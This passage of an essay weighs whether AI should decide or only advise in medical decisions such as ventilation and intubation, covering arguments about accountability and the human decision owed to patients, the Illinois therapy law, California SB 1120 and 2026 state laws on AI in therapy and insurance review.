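Whether a doctor can fairly be held responsible for a decision made with AI advice depends on how much time she has. If she has three days to decide about withdrawing ventilation, she can form her own view and answer for it. A doctor with 30 seconds between intubation attempts can be held responsible for how he handles the tube, but hardly for a hidden error in the software that advised him. Where no human could check the AI's answer, holding the hospital and manufacturer liable would be more honest than having a doctor sign off on it.

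The argument therefore rules out giving AI authority over decisions for which no person is accountable. It allows AI to give advice, but counts against advice that staff must sign for and cannot check. The person who decides must also be able to give reasons. "The computer put her chances below 1%" tells the patient's daughter very little if the doctor cannot say what the figure was based on or whether she agrees with it.

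### A human decision as something owed

The third argument does not depend on accuracy or blame:

1. Hospitals owe people whose lives are at stake a decision by someone who can listen to them and understand what they stand to lose.
2. Software cannot understand this.
3. So a human must decide.

The second premise depends on what understanding means. Earp and colleagues note that on some accounts, a system understands reasons if it handles them correctly, while other accounts require inner experience, which language models probably lack. A defender of the argument can accept this uncertainty. The family has grounds to think that the doctor deciding about a ventilator knows what the decision means, because she will die one day herself and may have lost a parent.

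Patients may care more about getting the right decision than about having a human make it. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel argue that keeping humans in the loop may make care worse, because AI alone could outperform doctors who use it. Suppose a team of doctors gave the ventilator to the patient who would benefit more in 80 of 100 shortages, and software did so in 90. The ten additional patients who lost out under the doctors would probably have preferred the software to decide.

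One reply is that calling the software "more accurate" assumes agreement about the right answer. Its 90% accuracy is better only if everyone accepts that the ventilator should go to the patient who would benefit more. The standard is even less clear for withdrawing treatment, because nobody can ask the patient afterwards. The objection is much stronger for diagnosis, where a later test can show whether the software or the clinician was right.

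The other reply is that the decision is distinct from how people reach and explain it. A doctor can listen to the family, tell them what the software found and take their objections seriously, even if she then follows its recommendation. That would meet much of the requirement in the first premise, but not if she had no power to act on what she heard, because listening would then be a formality.

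There is little evidence about what patients want, and the Swiss surveys of attitudes to AI did not cover ventilators. In a survey by Sermo, a network for doctors, 99% said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, according to eMarketer. Doctors know the work, but they also have an interest in keeping that authority, and the survey does not show what their patients would choose.

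If hospitals owe patients a human decision, a patient can presumably decline it. Someone who trusts software more than doctors could agree in advance to let it decide whether to withdraw ventilation. A general ban on letting software decide would deny that person the choice, so it would need another justification, such as protecting people who agreed under pressure. Individual consent isn't enough when two patients need the last ventilator, because one patient's agreement cannot bind the other. The community would have to agree on the method beforehand, and the patient who doesn't get the ventilator should at least be able to ask a person to check for mistakes.

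By this argument, AI should not have authority over patients who have not accepted it, and someone with real power must listen to them. This is no reason to withhold useful AI advice from that person, but patients should probably know about the advice. Tomlinson thinks doctors must tell them when AI has meaningfully influenced a decision about their care, though not about every program that runs in the background.

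### What Illinois and California forbid

Legislators have begun to reserve some health decisions for people, mainly in psychotherapy and insurance. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight but does not reserve any clinical decisions for people.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law on 1 August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not allow AI to:

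- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate with clients therapeutically;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

These prohibitions differ in strength. The rule on treatment plans permits a human-in-the-loop arrangement, since AI may draft a plan for the therapist to approve. The ban on therapeutic communication applies even if a therapist monitors every message. The ban on detecting emotions is the strictest because it prevents AI from providing information as well as making decisions. A therapist may not use software that indicates a client appears depressed, even if she would ignore the result.

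AI may still schedule appointments, process bills, prepare therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data under the therapist's review, and find outside services for clients. If the therapist records or transcribes a session for AI to use, the therapist must first tell the client in writing what the AI is for and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent. Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

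The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that is not presented as therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, so the limits on how professionals use AI do not appear to cover psychiatrists. Read literally, the same definition would stop psychiatrists from offering therapy, which the legislature almost certainly did not intend.

California's law applies when an insurer reviews whether care is medically necessary. Its supporters call it the Physicians Make Decisions Act, according to the California State Senate website, but it does not regulate how doctors treat patients. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect the following January, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*.

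*California SB 1120* (2024), reproduced in AGORA, bars AI, algorithms and other software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care based wholly or partly on medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. Because the law covers any software tool, an insurer cannot avoid it by using a fixed formula instead of AI.

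Insurers may still use software in the review, but it must consider the individual patient, must not rely solely on group data and must not discriminate. The state can inspect it. The law does not expressly forbid software to approve a request. The sentence that reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a professional refers back to a rule that covers only denials and modifications, though its wording could seem to include approvals.

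The law also requires an insurer that refuses care to give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. If the insurer decides during a hospital stay to stop paying for ventilation, the care must continue until the treating doctor has been told and has agreed on a plan for the patient. The reviewer must consider the evidence, but the law sets no minimum time for doing so. If an insurer allowed only seconds per case, the named reviewer could still take the blame for decisions they had little control over.

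### Similar laws in 2026

Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026, joining Illinois and Nevada (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Colorado's law took effect on 12 August. Maine's law, which took effect on 14 July, follows the Illinois pattern. According to the law firm Orrick, it lets professionals use AI for administrative and supplementary work if they take full responsibility for the results.

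Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) counts seven new laws on insurers. In Alabama, AI may not make a coverage decision alone, and insurers must certify every year that they check their AI for accuracy (Holland & Knight, 2026). The National Law Review reports that in Iowa, AI may carry out the initial review of a request but may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading it, and a qualified reviewer must make any denial. By itself, a rule against AI as the "sole basis" might still allow a reviewer to add just one sentence to the software's conclusion.

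Other states demand more of the reviewer. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Utah will require refusals to rest on the reviewer's independent medical judgment. An Arizona law signed in 2025 set a similar standard, effective July 2026, according to Fox News. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *5 states reforming prior authorization in 2026* (2026), Washington's law, which passed both chambers unanimously, lets AI approve requests but requires a health professional's review before a denial.

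Washington's asymmetry makes sense for insurance, because a wrong approval mostly costs money while a wrong denial can deprive a patient of treatment. It would be a poor model for intubation. A rule that let AI start ventilation but not withhold it would protect patients who want to live, but it would also let software override the 81-year-old's refusal.

### What human-only control costs

Excluding AI from a decision means giving up any accuracy it would have added. For predicting patients' wishes, that loss is small today, since the best result from the Swiss data is close to the usual figures for relatives. But if a predictor reached 80% accuracy while relatives stayed at 68%, relying on relatives alone would lead to 120 more wrong guesses per 1,000 patients. Many relatives also find these decisions very stressful. A prediction might relieve some of them, though it could distress others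 who disagreed with it.

Human review also takes time. California gives insurers up to five business days to review an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. If software may approve clear cases at once, only the patients it doesn't approve need to wait for a reviewer. In an emergency department, the delay comes from searching old records, which may take a doctor half an hour, while software might find a scanned refusal in seconds. Strict human-only control would forbid the software search, and a patient who had refused a ventilator in writing might spend the night on one.

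Reserving decisions for humans most harms people who have no clinician. If the law bans AI therapy, someone in a town without a therapist may be left with self-help material or nothing. Whether that is worse than an AI therapist depends on how safe the AI is, which a ban makes harder to find out. Similarly, a small hospital may have no doctor on site at night who can decide whether to intubate a patient. A doctor could make the decision over video, but only if the link works and someone at the bedside can place the tube.

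People could reduce all three problems by recording their wishes while they are well, but decades of campaigns have persuaded too few to do so. Earp and colleagues also cite a review that found no evidence that such planning changes decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match what patients wanted. Doctors will therefore still have to decide within minutes for patients like the 81-year-old, based on a relative's memory of one remark.
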